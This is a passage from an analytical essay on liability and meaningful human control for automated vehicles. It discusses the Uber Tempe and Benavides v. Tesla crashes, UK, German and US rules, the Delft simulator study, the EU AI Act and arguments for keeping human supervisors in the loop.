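| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
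| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as unknown and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

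#### What the software did

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's staff trained safety drivers to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course for practice.

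Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency before it acted. It did not alert the safety driver during that second. If braking at up to 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent the crash, the car only slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. If the car had begun braking at 7 metres per second squared 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39.

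The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever the ADS was engaged because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car would avoid the pedestrian or slow down considerably.

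#### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. But her lawyers said that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If so, Uber would bear more of the blame, but she still wasn't watching the road.

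The safety driver could have seen Herzberg in time. Police put an officer in dark clothes at the site with a bicycle, and another officer driving the same car could see her from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away an ordinary driver would have seen Herzberg. But the NTSB found a clear line of sight for the full 5.6 seconds before impact, and concluded that an attentive person would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

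#### What the company chose

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. So when Uber decided to have safety drivers work alone, it already knew that some were using their phones, or it found out soon afterwards.

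#### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its safety drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. A finding of probable cause does not assign fault or liability, and federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

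The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so another county's attorney, Polk, decided whether to charge the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023. The *Sentencing Order* (Superior Court of Arizona, Maricopa County, 2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to repay any economic losses the court might later set. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

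| Question | Answer in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Who or what caused the crash? | The software, Vasquez, Uber's managers and Herzberg, with weak state oversight in the background |
| Who was morally to blame? | Vasquez and Uber's managers, in shares that no court decided |
| Who was criminally liable? | Vasquez alone |
| Who paid? | Mainly Uber, through a settlement |

#### Whether Vasquez was a crumple zone

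The first part of Elish's idea fits Vasquez's case badly. She could not change the software, but she had a brake pedal, a clear view and several seconds. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly. That would be a good defence for a fallback-ready user who was waiting for an alert. But a safety driver has to watch the whole time, and the prosecutor was right that this was central to Vasquez's job.

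Uber's managers had more control than Vasquez over whether the car could brake hard, whether a second person was on board and whether anyone checked the videos. They also had more time to think about these things. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was only a matter of time once she was working alone. It was fair to hold Vasquez responsible, but the criminal case held only her responsible. Poor management is not automatically a crime, so the lack of charges against Uber doesn't prove that prosecutors favoured the company. But the outcome shows how a criminal case can hold only the person in the seat responsible, even when investigators have found serious failures higher up in the company.

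### Benavides v. Tesla

The driver in the Tempe crash was an employee of the company, which settled. In Florida, a federal jury had to divide the fault between a private owner and a manufacturer.

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the dark on Card Sound Road in the Florida Keys, with its Autopilot driver assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit an SUV parked off the road, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was speeding and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

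The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot was defective because it worked on a road it wasn't suited to, checked attention only through the driver's hands on the wheel, and had emergency braking that didn't respond to objects outside the lane. They also claimed that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. In earlier cases Tesla had often succeeded by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the first fatal Autopilot case to reach a jury was brought on behalf of a driver who had been drinking, and that Tesla won. Benavides and Angulo, however, had not chosen to use Autopilot or agreed to any warning about it.

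The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Compensatory damages were divided according to those shares. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla owes him 33% of that, or $23.1 million. It owes another $19.5 million for Benavides's death, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which did not depend on the 33% share, bringing the total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), and McGee had settled separately.

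In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it, and that he had neither read nor followed the warnings. The point about the accelerator is a good answer to the complaint about braking, because a driver who presses the pedal is telling the car to go. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the road. Nobody can know whether McGee would have watched the road or reached for the phone anyway if Autopilot had refused to work there, and juries exist partly to settle such questions.

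Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026 (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Curley reported that Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla may pay less even if it loses on liability, because it also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award, which would limit them to about $128 million here.

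Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both groups have money at stake. The Chamber's warning would matter more if the verdict discouraged emergency braking, which has a good safety record. Supervised steering has shown no clear benefit in crash data, so if a carmaker became more careful about where drivers could use it, that would probably cause few additional deaths.

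The verdict spread the blame more widely than the criminal case in Tempe did. The jury assigned McGee twice Tesla's share, but it accepted that a maker can also be at fault when its product makes a driver's carelessness more likely or more dangerous.

### British, German and American rules

#### The United Kingdom

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives, so the police can't prosecute them if it runs a red light. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts.

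An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for the driving instead. Regulators can fine it, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Hiding safety information from regulators is a crime.

When the car issues a transition demand, it gives the user a set period to take over. The user's immunity lasts through that period and then ends, even if the user has done nothing. The car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

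An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If a listed automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, who don't have to prove a software defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The 2018 Act has been in force since 2021, but drivers cannot yet rely on the main protections of the 2024 Act. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full 2024 Act in the second half of 2027.

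#### Germany

Germany added rules on automation to its existing Road Traffic Act. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for injuries that its operation causes, regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance covers this liability. The only general exception is for an extraordinary outside event, and a software error doesn't qualify.

Since 2017 the law has also treated the person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver, even while the system is driving. The driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, on request or when it is obvious that the system can no longer cope. After a crash, the law presumes the driver was at fault, but a driver who can show they met these duties doesn't have to pay. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system and when the system issues a takeover request, so there should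 be evidence of whether the driver met these duties.

The keeper's insurer can seek its money back from the manufacturer if the car was defective. A new EU directive makes this somewhat easier by expressly counting software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so cars already on the road stay under the old rules.

#### The United States

American states mostly rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. An injured person sues the driver, the manufacturer or both, and has to prove that the driver was careless or the car defective. Legal responsibility at Level 3 is "murky", according to a law journal article cited by TimesLIVE. Analysts expect eyes-off systems to increase the chance that the manufacturer will be liable.

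Traffic law has had a simpler problem with robotaxis, which have no driver to ticket. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped one for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a citation, as Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reported. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when its vehicle breaks a traffic law.

A notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on what the state's DMV does next. Under the new rules, the DMV can restrict a company's operations without suspending its whole permit. A restriction probably worries a robotaxi company more than a ticket would. A fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a company with thousands of cars, but the freeway ban in November took away part of Waymo's service.

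### A stopped lorry, four seconds after the request

Suppose the woman on the motorway is reading in a Level 3 car at 110 km/h when the car detects a broken-down lorry in her lane and issues a takeover request. She still hasn't touched the controls when the car hits the lorry four seconds and about 120 metres later, injuring the lorry driver.

The system was still driving and, under UN Regulation 157, should itself have braked for the lorry. The crash therefore suggests that the system was faulty or detected the hazard too late.

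| | UK, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can prosecutors charge her over the driving? | No, because the transition period is still running | Only if she broke her duties, for example by falling asleep | It depends on the state, and few cases offer guidance |
| Who pays the lorry driver first? | The car's insurer | The insurer of the car's keeper | In many states, whoever settles or loses the lawsuit |
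| What must the lorry driver prove? | That the car caused the crash while driving itself | That the car's operation caused the injury | That she was negligent or the car was defective |
| What does the manufacturer face? | Action by the regulator and a claim from the insurer | A product liability claim | A lawsuit, possibly punitive damages, and a possible recall |

A German court would have to decide whether four seconds was an undue delay. Many healthy people take longer in simulators, so the driver would have a good defence if she was awake. An American jury could still assign her part of the fault on the same evidence, as the Florida jury did with McGee, but her case is much stronger than his because the manufacturer had told her she could look away.

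Now suppose she grabs the wheel after three seconds, swerves and clips the lorry. In Britain she stops being a user-in-charge once she controls the car, so she loses the immunity she would have kept by sitting still. German and American courts would also look at her steering. Any sensible court would make allowance for a person who had one second to deal with an emergency she didn't create. The British rule would still be fairer with an explicit defence for the first few seconds after a takeover, since people should not be safer from prosecution if they do nothing.

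The British and German rules are better for the lorry driver, who is compensated without having to prove what went wrong in a computer. The British scheme also covers the woman if she is hurt. Germany gives her less protection, because the keeper's strict liability generally excludes the person driving, and the law still counts her as the driver.

### Whether somebody must stay on board

One argument for keeping a person in the vehicle, even if they don't make it safer, is that when somebody dies, another person should have to explain what happened, face the family and, if necessary, be punished. Software can't do this. A company can pay, but its shareholders bear the cost, and each employee can blame someone else. A person on board can be identified and can lose their licence. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic long required every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since 2022 an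 amendment has let automated driving systems satisfy that rule where national law allows it.

Payment alone is indeed not enough. A family can be paid without learning why their daughter died, and a rich company can treat damages as a running cost. But putting a person in the vehicle solves this only if that person has the control and knowledge to prevent a crash. Otherwise, as Elish warns, the person is there to be blamed. The car in the Tempe crash had a human on board, but her presence didn't make the company's managers answer for their choices in court. If anything, it made them easier to overlook.

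A company can be held responsible for a crash even when the car has no driver. Regulators can demand its records, restrict its fleet and withdraw its permit, and courts can make it pay. Cruise lost its driverless permits within weeks of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. A company can also fix a fault in all its cars at once, which no individual driver can do.

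Holding the company responsible works only if it tells the truth and regulators have the power and staff to check. Cruise, for example, failed to mention to regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A small company could also go bankrupt before paying its victims, so compulsory insurance matters more when there is no driver to sue.

It is still reasonable to want a named person to answer for a crash, and the law can name someone outside the vehicle. The master of an autonomous ship may work ashore, and Germany's technical supervisor doesn't have to be in the vehicle. But the supervisor handles individual stops and doesn't decide how the software brakes or how many staff are on duty. Executives make those decisions, so a law meant to hold a person responsible for them should name an executive with the authority to take the fleet off the road.

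## Meaningful human control and the human-centric approach

The philosophical idea of meaningful human control combines two requirements. Automated cars must behave in ways that people have good reason to want. Someone with authority over them, such as an executive who can take a fleet off the road, must also understand what the cars can and can't do, or she can't fairly be held responsible for them.

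Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s, when they demanded that people, not computers, decide whether to use lethal force. Many governments accepted the principle without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined it and began to apply it to self-driving cars. They adapted a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when the process behind their decisions responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with agoraphobia may know that they should help an injured person in the street but be unable to go outside, so their behaviour doesn't respond to a reason they accept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a machine together with the people who design,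 regulate and use it.

### Tracking and tracing

Tracking means the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. For a car, these include the driver's wish to arrive safely, a cyclist's need for space and the traffic rules. The system must also respond to these reasons in situations that haven't happened yet. For example, the car would brake if a child were in the road, but not if the road were clear.

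A system can perform well and still fail at tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but by detecting snow in the background. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had a similar fault, because it responded to a supposed side impact rather than to the person underneath it.

Tracing means that the system's behavior can be linked to at least one person who designs or uses it, and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of a crash. A drunk driver, for example, can't drive properly but is responsible for having chosen to drink. With automation, the responsible person may be an engineer or a manager.

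Suppose a commuter in a Level 2 car rests a hand on the wheel while thinking about work. Like the Ford in the San Antonio crash, his car does not respond to some stationary vehicles at motorway speed, and the manual doesn't mention this. When the car approaches a broken-down van, neither he nor the software responds to the strongest reason to brake, so tracking fails. Tracing may fail too, because nobody understands both the car's limits and their own responsibility for the driving. The commuter knows he is responsible but overestimates the car, and the engineers who know its limits regard braking for the van as his job.

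Suppose a driverless shuttle runs at low speed on a fixed route, gives way to pedestrians, follows the traffic rules and stops safely when a sensor fails. A manager at the operating company has studied its weaknesses and chosen the route with them in mind, and she knows that she will have to answer for any injury. This shuttle could meet both conditions without anyone on board operating it. Separating it from other traffic would make tracking easier still, because it would face fewer situations that it might handle wrongly. Unattended metros have long relied on such separation.

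Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. A company that deliberately programmed its cars to speed past schools would also have meaningful control over them and be fully to blame.

### Near and distant reasons

A driver may steer right for several reasons at once: to leave the motorway, to get home, and to get there safely. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the system does. The intention to steer or brake is near, the plan for the trip is more distant, and laws and social norms are more distant still. Laws and norms also bring in people outside the car, such as lawmakers. The scale extends Michon's three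 kinds of driving effort, which cover only the driver's own reasons.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the idea of meaningful human control to analyse the fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, in which a car on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path. The car responded well to the driver's near reasons, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But it did not respond to his more distant intention to reach his destination alive. It failed to detect the lorry, and it had no way of recognising that he wasn't ready to step in, so it could not respond by stopping somewhere safe.

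They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more meaningful control. Control in this sense doesn't require moving the wheel. A car that brakes for a lorry its driver hasn't noticed does what the driver wants without the driver doing anything.

To show how a designer might use the scale, they suggest a simple policy in which the car acts on the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one example, Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog and is about to hit a wreck she can't see. Her car steers around it, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. In another, John sees a crash and tries to drive past without helping. His car takes over, pulls over and calls the emergency services, because the legal duty to help outranks his wish to go home.

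Most people would welcome Lucy's car, but John's is much harder to accept. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't insist on a car like John's, and they note that a society could choose a policy that gives drivers more freedom. Overruling the driver is also difficult in practice, because the car has to work out why the driver is pressing the accelerator. The driver may have made a mistake, as the driver in the *Benavides* case apparently did while reaching for his phone, or may be escaping from a danger the car hasn't detected.

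### Four properties that designers can check

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to build from directly. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned them into four properties that a team can work on while designing and running a system.

| Property | What it requires | An example from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Stated limits on where and how the system ought to operate, and means of keeping it within them | A decision on whether robotaxis should run while school buses pick up children |
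| Compatible representations | People and software have matching pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | A driver who wrongly expects the car to brake for a stopped van lacks this |
| Ability and authority | People have the skill, time and power to do what they answer for | A brake pedal and one second's warning give authority without much ability |
| Links to responsible people | People know that they are responsible when they decide, and records later show who decided what | A crash report that omits the remote operator breaks the link |

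An ordinary operational design domain describes where a system *can* work, and the moral version adds where it *should* work, given the people it affects. Austin's school district raised this question when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets during school-bus hours, although those streets were within the cars' technical domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that designers use interviews and workshops to find out what matters to people, but they accept that the boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree. A stated moral domain would have made Waymo take a position on school buses before its cars started passing them, though it would not have settled the argument in Austin.

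The property most relevant to oversight is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The supervisor of a Level 2 car has the authority to brake at any time and full responsibility for doing so, but has trouble staying attentive enough to use that authority. On this view, it would be fairer to either improve the supervisor's ability or move some of the responsibility to the manufacturer.

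### The Delft simulator study

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, tested whether drivers feel that they have meaningful control. In the study, 24 people used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. They drove along a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h and repeatedly moved into the opposite lane to overtake slower traffic. They had no pedals, so they could affect only the steering.

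Each person drove once by hand and then eight times with automation, four times in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. The driver could feel the automation's force through the wheel, and the automation could detect the driver's. In traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough to take full control. The automation began taking over again about a second after the driver let go.

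In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and would have hit the motorcycle if the driver had not stepped in. After each trial, participants rated statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task" from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the silent failure | Faster, by 1.33 standard deviations |
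| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Strongest push on the wheel | Weaker, by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Number of takeovers | Higher, by 1.37 standard deviations |
| Feeling in control, understanding the car and working with it | Higher, in an exploratory analysis |
| Feeling responsible | High in both, with no significant difference |

Shared control did better on most of these measures, which supports the idea of leaving the driver something to do. But George and colleagues measured reaction times and takeovers differently in the two modes, which weakens that comparison. In shared control, they counted a response when the driver's force opposed the automation's, and in traded control, when the driver took over the steering. A driver who was just holding the wheel firmly might therefore register a response sooner in shared control.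 The longer time to collision doesn't have this problem, but that difference was small.

George and colleagues made 15 predictions about how drivers' ratings of their feelings would relate to their behaviour, and the data confirmed only one. Drivers felt that the car understood them better when its steering force opposed theirs less, although it was following a prerecorded path that took no account of them. Contrary to another prediction, people who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to feel more in control. A carmaker that tuned its system until customers felt in control might therefore not make them any safer.

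Participants felt responsible in both modes, apparently because the instructions had told them that they must step in. Telling people they are responsible seems to make them feel so, whether or not the system gives them much control. If Elish is right about moral crumple zones, this is troubling, because drivers may accept blame for crashes they had little chance of preventing. In their written answers, however, some participants described losing the sense of responsibility. One felt less responsible when shared control forced the car into a move, and another when traded control left them with nothing to do.

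The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. The controllers were deliberately simple, with no warnings or takeover requests, and George and colleagues present the findings as a trial of their method. Each rating came from a single question, and the exploratory results were not corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants also met eight failures in about 14 minutes of automated driving, after a warning that the system might cause collisions. This gave them strong reason to stay alert, unlike an owner whose car has driven well for a year, so the study can't show which mode would better counter the loss of vigilance that affects real supervisors.

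### Whether the idea is too vague

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined and complained that it gives engineers no concrete guidance. The four properties address part of this criticism but do not specify how much control is enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard each property as a matter of degree. They think that a system completely lacking one of them is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short.

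It is also unclear whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the *relevant* reasons, and they leave the choice of those reasons to ethics and politics. Yet their example of a commander's unlawful attack passes the test because the weapon responds to the commander's own bad reasons. Tracking could therefore mean responding to what people ought to want or to what somebody does want. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) also finds an ambiguity in the account, and a conflict between tracking and ethical theories on which everyone has the same moral reasons. For example, if a car should do whatever causes least harm, it hardly matters whether the driver or the lawmaker wants it.

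A vague standard can still be usable. Courts routinely apply "reasonable care", which is also vague, because a long record of decided cases gives the phrase content. Meaningful human control has no similar record. At present it works well for finding out what went wrong, as in the example of the commuter and the van, but it works badly as a test that vehicles must pass, and a regulator could not fairly refuse a permit because a robotaxi had too little of it.

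### Three readings of "human-centric"

Policy documents more often describe good automation as "human-centric" or "human-centred", which is even vaguer. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), for example, describes a human-centred approach as one that meets human needs, ensures human control, highlights responsibility and enhances welfare, but these aims can place different requirements on a car.

Suppose a woman is driving home manually late at night and starts to nod off. Her car has an ADS that could drive on this road.

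If "human-centric" means that people keep control, the car should warn a drowsy driver and leave the decision to her. If it means that people's limits shape the design, engineers should expect drowsiness and design the car to detect it early and offer to take over while she is still alert enough to answer. If it means that people's interests come first, the car should take over even if she refuses, provided it drives better than she does in that state, because she and everyone else on the road will be safer.

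Van Nes and colleagues use "human-centric" mostly to mean that design should start from people's limits. For drivers at least, they would replace the SAE levels with three modes. In the first, the driver is always in charge, whatever help the car provides. In the second, the driver can briefly do something else but must be able to resume driving within a few seconds. In the third, "Time to Sleep", the driver is free for long periods, possibly several hours. The car would show how much time was left, so the driver would know whether to send a text message or start a film.

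They also propose a "mediator", a system that continuously compares how fit the driver and the automation are to drive and gives control to the fitter one. When the driver is unfit and the automation is working well, they write that the automation should "(offer to) take the control". The brackets leave open an important choice between offering to take over, which respects the driver's control, and taking over without asking, which puts her safety first.

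Two European ethics guidelines also combine the readings. Germany's ethics commission on automated and connected driving, appointed by the transport ministry, published 20 rules in 2017. It put people's interests first by saying that governments should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. To account for people's limits, it asked for systems that almost never need to hand over control abruptly and that adapt to how people communicate, so that people don't have to adapt to them. It protected human control by requiring that it always be clear whether the person or the system is responsible for the driving.

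The expert group that advised the European Commission on driverless mobility published 20 recommendations in 2020. It gave most weight to people's interests, including those of people outside the vehicle. It said automated vehicles should reduce physical harm and adapt their behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, instead of leaving these road users to cope with new dangers. The group also wanted clear duties for everyone involved, from manufacturers to users. Santoni de Sio's membership of the group helps explain why this resembles tracing.

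### How far the EU AI Act applies to vehicles

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, this means the overseer must know what the system can and can't do, be able to spot and deal with problems, avoid relying on it too much, and be able to stop it or change what it does. They reviewed 12 articles on automation and found that writers often treat oversight as much the same as transparency. They argue that oversight goes further, because an operator who can see what a system is doing may still be unable to step in.

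Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to self-driving cars. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in a briefing. The Act mostly leaves products under this regime to their own safety law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the few articles that still apply to high-risk AI in such products, and Article 14 isn't among them. The original Act of 2024 had a similar exclusion, which also covers AI in trains, aircraft and ships' equipment.

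Article 14 can still affect cars indirectly. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules for automated vehicles that concern AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, "shall be taken into account", according to the European Commission's *Article 109*. But this duty applies to the Commission, not to carmakers, and taking a requirement into account is weaker than meeting it. The duty can affect only later rules and revisions, because the EU's first detailed rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022, before the AI Act existed. Article 14 will, however, apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, once the postponed obligations for high-risk systems take effect.

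The exclusion is defensible, because vehicle rules can deal with matters that a general law can't, such as how many seconds a driver has to take over. Copying Article 14 word for word could do harm if regulators concluded that somebody must watch every robotaxi, ready to press a stop button. That person would struggle to stay alert, as Level 2 drivers do, and would also be watching delayed video. The Commission would do better to ask for what makes oversight effective, such as enough remote staff to handle a blackout and a manager who can withdraw the fleet.

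### When the readings conflict

Human control and human interests conflict whenever a system drives better than the person who wants to drive. The German commission recognised this in a single rule, which said that introducing more highly automated vehicles might be ethically required if they could prevent harm, but that a law forcing people to use fully automated transport would be ethically questionable. The commission didn't say how many deaths would outweigh the freedom to drive.

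The interests can also conflict. John wants to go home, while the people in the wreck need help. Van Nes and colleagues discuss a milder case, a driver distracted by a phone call. Cutting off the call would restore attention fastest but would annoy the driver, so they prefer warnings that gradually become more intrusive. With these warnings, the driver stays distracted a few seconds longer, which adds risk for the driver and for other people.

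Designing around people's limits avoids some of these conflicts, but not all. A car that detects drowsiness early can prompt its driver to hand over control before it has to override her. If she refuses and is plainly falling asleep, the car should take over or stop, because the people in the oncoming lane have not agreed to the risk. Her wish to drive deserves more weight when she is alert and the evidence that the system drives better is weak.

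## The safety argument for keeping people in the loop

While the evidence for a driving system is still weak, it seems prudent to keep somebody on hand who can correct it. Unions, safety advocates and some lawmakers rely on this idea, usually without spelling it out. It has four premises:

1. Automated systems meet situations that they mishandle.
2. A person can notice and correct enough of these mistakes.
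3. The person prevents more harm than their presence causes.
4. Waiting costs less than removing the person too early.

If all four are true, a person should stay in the loop until there is good evidence that full automation is safe.

This argument is only about safety, and wanting a driver on board who can be held responsible for a crash is a separate reason. The premises depend on amounts, such as how many corrections are "enough", so the argument can succeed for one vehicle and fail for another.

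### Mistakes that automated systems still make

Few people dispute that automated systems mishandle some situations. Waymo's cars have driven into construction closures and passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration was responding to such mishaps by developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

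City traffic also depends on hand signals from police and cyclists, and on eye contact between drivers to settle who goes first. A study of automated buses by Traffic21, a transport research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, found no equivalent for automated vehicles, Smart Cities Dive reported in 2022. Software has improved since then, but roadworks and school buses still cause trouble.

The usual objection is that people make mistakes too. On the morning a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, five human drivers also passed the bus. This doesn't refute the premise that the system makes some mistakes a person could correct, but it does show that requiring the system to make no mistakes before removing the person would be unfair.

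### Whether a person can catch them

People do step in when automation goes wrong, as thousands of recorded takeovers show. Supporters of human operators also point to aviation. In 2009 a US Airways jet hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia airport and lost both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took control and landed the plane on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Greg Regan, who leads the transport section of the AFL-CIO, an American union federation, told Smart Cities Dive that aircraft still have qualified pilots because that is the safest way to fly them.

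The Hudson landing is good evidence about only one kind of failure. The loss of both engines was obvious to everyone in the cockpit, and two highly trained pilots had a few minutes to deal with it. A person supervising a car may have no warning and only seconds to react.

Supervisors also become less attentive when little goes wrong. Koopman and Osyk (2019) concluded from this, in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, that supervising a test vehicle safely gets harder as the vehicle improves. A safety driver expects mistakes from a prototype that makes one every few minutes, but has little reason to expect one after thousands of miles without any.

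### How a better machine can make the pair less safe

Koopman and Osyk treat the supervisor and the automation as a single system. Its failure rate includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with it. Adding the crashes that the supervisor causes gives a simple formula:

Supervised crash rate = h(1 − c) + i

Here *h* is the number of hazards the system mishandles per million miles, each of which would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. *c* is the share of these hazards that the person catches, and *i* is the number of crashes the person causes per million miles. In the following invented example, *i* is zero.

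| | Early system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled hazards per million miles (*h*) | 100 | 10 |
| Share that the person catches (*c*) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |

The improved system makes a tenth as many mistakes, yet crashes happen twice as often because the supervisor now misses one mistake in five instead of one in 100. To keep the crash rate at one per million miles, the supervisor would have to catch at least 90% of the mistakes. Companies should therefore tighten supervision as a prototype improves, although they will be tempted to relax it.

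The effect disappears once the machine is good enough. If it mishandled only one hazard per million miles, the crash rate would be no higher than with the early system, even if the supervisor slept through the whole trip. The dangerous period is in between, when the system fails rarely but still too often to drive alone.

It is hard to measure *c* because neither crash reports nor takeover recordings cover every mistake. A company that films its safety drivers and stores its vehicles' sensor data could estimate *c* by simulating what would have happened after each takeover if the driver had done nothing.

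#### Crashes that the person causes

A supervisor who rarely acts causes few crashes, which is the main support for the premise that people prevent more harm than they cause. But *i* is not zero, because a startled driver can swerve into the next lane. Tesla's remote operators have driven its cars into a fence and a barricade, and a remote agent gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus. A person on board can also get hurt.

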